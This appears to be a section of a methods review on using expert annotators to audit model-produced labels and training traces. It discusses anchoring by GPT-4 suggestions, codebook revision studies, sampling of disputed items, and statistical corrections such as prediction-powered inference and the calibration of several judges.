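The rise in false alarms is a bigger problem than it first appears, because most answers in real use are correct. Suppose 90 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Raising detection from 23% to 82% catches 53 more of them, but a 29-point rise in false alarms also flags 264 more correct answers, which someone has to recheck or throw away. Scale thinks this is worthwhile because its first priority is to keep wrong answers out of the data it delivers. In its production work, final reviewers flagged 1% of items after the debate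 step, down from 9%. Scale sells the data, so it has an interest in these results, and the problems are private.

### Whether suggestions sway reviewers

Physicians checked MedCalc-Bench without seeing the models' answers. Many annotation tools instead show reviewers a model's label to confirm or change, which seems to save time.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, five people marked the themes in each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list of tags, a list labelled as coming from AI, or highlighted options on the form.

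| | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

People who saw suggestions felt more confident about the task but took longer, perhaps partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions also changed how the labels described the community. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, while those who saw a list of tags found it in 19.

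GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had not seen its suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had. (F1 combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of right labels it found.) GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. Developers who measure a model against labels made with the help of its suggestions will therefore overrate it.

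The experiment doesn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. The task had no correct answers, the unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes they had missed.

It also leaves open whether experts are less swayed than crowdworkers, which Schroeder and colleagues consider possible. Experts have more knowledge to help them reject a bad suggestion, but developers tend to give them the hardest items, where plausible wrong suggestions are also hardest to reject.

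Scale used a version of its debate system to give experts feedback while they worked, without revealing the answer. Only 15% of the experts engaged with the feedback, and 87% of those changed a wrong answer to the right one. The experts who engaged may have been those who already doubted their work, and Scale doesn't report how many right answers became wrong, so these results don't establish how well experts resist bad advice.

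### Showing the reasoning without the label

In *ReasonScaffold*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) tried to keep a model's help while reducing its influence. For each of two tasks, four experienced annotators labelled 500 remarks from conversations. One task was to judge whether a remark was positive, negative or neutral, and the other whether it expressed an opinion. The annotators then read a model's explanation of each remark, without seeing the model's label, and could revise their own.

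Average kappa between annotators rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinions. Yet the annotators revised only 0.74% of their sentiment labels and 1.05% of their opinion labels. Such small changes can raise kappa this much only if almost all the remarks have the same label. Revising 0.74% of labels can lower the average disagreement between two annotators by at most 1.48 points. Kappa is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, so if chance disagreement $d$ stayed about the same,

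$$0.98-0.76\le\frac{0.0148}{d},$$

which means that $d$ was at most 6.7%. A typical pair of annotators would then have gone from disagreeing on about 8 of the 500 remarks to disagreeing on about 1.

So the rise in kappa comes from a few remarks, and Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava did not measure whether the new labels were more accurate. An explanation can also make its withheld label obvious, so the annotators may have agreed because they all followed the same hint. A group that reconsidered its labels without reading the explanations would have shown how much reconsidering alone raises agreement.

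A simpler precaution is to have annotators decide before they see any model output. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt*, at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators labelled what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as age or diet. A senior expert then examined selected cases where the annotator and a model disagreed.

### Improving the instructions

Experts can affect every item a model labels by improving its instructions, rather than correcting labels one at a time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using experts to improve a *codebook*, a document that defines each label and explains when to apply it.

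The study used transcripts of mathematics tutoring for school pupils. Two education experts, both experienced teachers with doctorates, had defined 29 kinds of tutoring move, with a thirtieth label for everything else. They wrote the first codebook by January 2026 and revised it until July, meeting weekly to compare labels and discuss disagreements. In those months they agreed on labels for 4,032 of the tutors' remarks, which became the test set.

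For the experiment, six models from different companies used the January codebook to label 6,595 other remarks. The researchers measured how much the models disagreed about each one by

$$D=\frac{-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$. If all six agree, $D$ is 0. If they split three against three it is 0.39, and if each chooses a different label it is 1.

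The same two experts then helped GPT-5.6 Sol to revise the January codebook in three separate ways:

- They edited revisions that the model had written after examining the disputed remarks.
- They answered the model's questions about where one label ends and another begins, without seeing the remarks themselves.
- They labelled 120 disputed remarks and gave a reason for each label, without seeing the models' labels.

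The six models labelled the test set using each resulting codebook. The table gives their accuracy against the experts' labels, averaged over eight ways of combining the models' votes.

| Codebook | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| January codebook | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts edited 12 entries, others unchanged | 0.9 | 52.0% |
| Experts edited 12 entries, model revised the others | 0.9 | 53.7% |
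| Experts answered questions (best version) | 3.0 | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| July codebook, revised by the experts over six months | About 300 for the whole project | 57.8% |

Editing the model's revisions achieved almost nothing. The model had information that the six models disagreed about a remark, but not which label the experts would choose, so its revisions were guesses. The labels and reasons supplied the missing information. The experts who edited may also have accepted plausible wording too readily, as the crowdworkers did with GPT-4's tags. But editing took less than a third as long as the other methods, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

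The improvement was greatest on the labels the models had disagreed about most. On the ten most disputed, F1 rose from 0.30 with the January codebook to 0.57 after the experts had labelled remarks and given reasons. On the ten least disputed, it rose from 0.66 to 0.73.

The comparison with the July codebook needs more caution. The few hours in the table don't include the six months the experts had already spent learning to make these distinctions. New experts might give less useful reasons. The original experts also labelled the remarks last, after editing entries and answering questions. During the six months, they did not go back to change labels they had already agreed on, so some labels in the test set may follow older rules that the July codebook had replaced. This would lower the codebook's score.

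The methods also differ partly because of how much of the codebook the model could change. When experts answered questions and the model revised only 12 entries, accuracy reached at most 58.0%. It rose to 60.5% when the model could also revise other entries that the answers mentioned, 25 in all. The experts' labels and reasons led to changes in 24 entries.

He and colleagues studied one project with two experts, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. Even with the best codebook, the models disagreed with the experts on more than a third of the remarks.

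The Duolingo project also used models to improve instructions, but language experts wrote the final text. For each language, GPT-4o summarised patterns in up to 50 positive and 50 negative examples of a label, and the experts turned its summaries into common guidelines. These settled questions such as whether "This is a vegetarian restaurant" shows that the speaker is vegetarian. (It doesn't.)

The guidelines made a large difference to the models' labels. Adding them to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's average F1 across nine labels from 63.5% to 76.8%. For "meat-eater", F1 rose from 51.7% to 85.7%, but for "serious", a vaguer label, it fell slightly. The annotators who produced the test labels followed the same guidelines, so these scores measure how well a model applies Duolingo's rules, not whether the rules are right. For training data, applying the rules well may be enough if experts have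 approved them.

### What disputed items leave out

The medical audit, the tutoring study and the Duolingo project all sent experts the items on which models disagreed with each other or with existing labels. There is good evidence that such items are hard for people too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labelled texts from 14 published studies. Two randomly chosen labels for the same text were 14 percentage points more likely to differ for the texts on which models agreed least than for those on which they agreed most.

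A sample of disputed items misses errors that all the models share, and it overstates the dataset's error rate, as the physicians' 50 items from MedCalc-Bench did. To estimate how many labels in the whole dataset are wrong, experts need to label a random sample, or one chosen with known probabilities.

### Estimating the share of sound traces

Suppose a judge passes a share $\hat p$ of the traces in a dataset, and we want to know the share $p$ that is really sound. If it passes a share TPR of the sound traces (its *true-positive rate*) and a share FPR of the unsound ones (its *false-positive rate*), then

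$$\hat p=p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR},$$

and therefore

$$p=\frac{\hat p-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

If the judge passes 80% of traces, with a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, the corrected share is $(0.80-0.30)/(0.95-0.30)$, or 77%.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the two rates. If the false-positive rate for these traces is really 0.50, the share of sound traces is 67%. Rates measured on one teacher's traces may be wrong for another's. The formula also becomes unstable when the judge accepts sound and unsound traces at nearly the same rate. With rates of 0.95 and 0.90, a change of one percentage point in $\hat p$ moves the estimate by 20 points.

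*Prediction-powered inference* uses expert labels more directly. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, describe it as a way to correct the bias of automatic labels with a small set of human ones, while also giving a valid margin of error. In its basic form, it takes the judge's average over all $N$ traces and adds the average difference between expert and judge on a random sample of $n$:

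$$\hat p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j).$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the judge passes a trace and $y$ is 1 if the expert does. Otherwise they are 0.

Suppose the dataset has 10,000 traces and experts read 200 of them at random.

| | Expert: sound | Expert: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: passes | 146 | 14 | 160 |
| Judge: rejects | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

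The judge passes 80% of the full dataset. In the sample of 200 traces, it passes 160 and the experts pass 154. The average difference is $-6/200$, or $-3$ percentage points, so the corrected share is again 77%.

The two methods give the same estimate here but differ in precision. The experts' 200 labels alone give a standard error of about 3.0 points. Prediction-powered inference lowers it to about 2.3, because the judge and the experts usually agree and only their disagreements add uncertainty. Experts would have to label about 325 traces to match that precision without the judge.

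The first formula has a standard error of about 3.2 points when both of the judge's rates are estimated from the same 200 labels, which is slightly worse than ignoring the judge. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' finding that using a judge to estimate accuracy rarely saves human work. The formula is more useful when a developer already knows the judge's rates from a large earlier sample of the same kind of traces.

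### Choosing and checking the sample

Developers may also want to know how closely a judge's scores follow an expert's, for example to decide whether to use the judge. To estimate this, Unell and colleagues draw 20 random subsets of the data and measure how well the judge's scores correlate with other models' scores in each. They then send experts the subset in which this correlation is closest to its value in the whole dataset.

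Across 15 datasets, having experts label a subset typical of agreement between models lowered the average error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, or gave the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer expert labels. In a medical example, it saved about $1,000. The method works only if the subset is also typical of agreement with experts. Unlike random sampling, it doesn't guarantee that the estimate will be right on average over many samples.

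Choosing items carefully cannot make up for unreliable labels. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on answers about hospital records with those of three medical students, who read 100 random items. The students' kappa was only 0.287, largely because one of them, who had not yet had clinical training, was much stricter. The standard was the students' majority verdict, which they individually matched on 89%, 87% and 80% of items. With two possible verdicts, at most one of the three students can be outvoted on an item, so they must have disagreed on $11+13+20=44$ of the 100 items.

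A different panel of experts could have set a noticeably different standard, and the usual margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. Statistical correction brings the judge's average into line with that of the experts who labelled the sample, so it also carries over any mistakes they make consistently. It can't measure what experts can't see, such as a teacher model's preference passed on through lists of numbers.

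### Why the wrong labels remain

Correcting the average doesn't change the dataset. In the example above, the judge passed about 8,000 of the 10,000 traces. The sample suggests that about 700 of these are unsound and that about 400 of the 2,000 rejected traces are sound. Experts have identified 14 of the unsound traces and 8 of the wrongly rejected ones. The developer doesn't know which traces make up the rest, so a student model trained on the passed traces will still learn from nearly all of the 700 unsound ones.

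To remove more unsound traces, the developer needs a probability that each trace is sound. One judge provides only two such probabilities: 91% (146/160) for traces it passes and 20% (8/40) for traces it rejects. Using several judges can separate the traces further.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses a labelled sample to turn many judges' votes into such probabilities. If judges err independently and a judge is right with probability $a$, the best weight for its vote is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. This is 0.85 for a judge that is right 70% of the time and $-0.85$ for one that is right 30% of the time. The negative weight reverses the second judge's vote, which makes it as informative as the first judge's. A further adjustment on the labelled items corrects probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

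On four sets of paired responses, using all the judges gave better probabilities than using only the five most accurate. This is consistent with the earlier result that weak judges can lower the accuracy of a majority vote, which counts every vote equally. In Li's tests too, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy when the final adjustment was left out.

The gains were small in absolute terms. On the set with the largest relative gain, the typical probability given to the correct answer rose from about 98.7% to 99.4%. Li also used half of each set for calibration, and these halves ranged from 175 labelled pairs to almost 1,500. A developer with 200 expert labels would be near the bottom of that range.

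The developer can use these probabilities to discard the traces least likely to be sound and send the uncertain ones to experts, but an unsound trace that every judge passes will probably stay in the training set.
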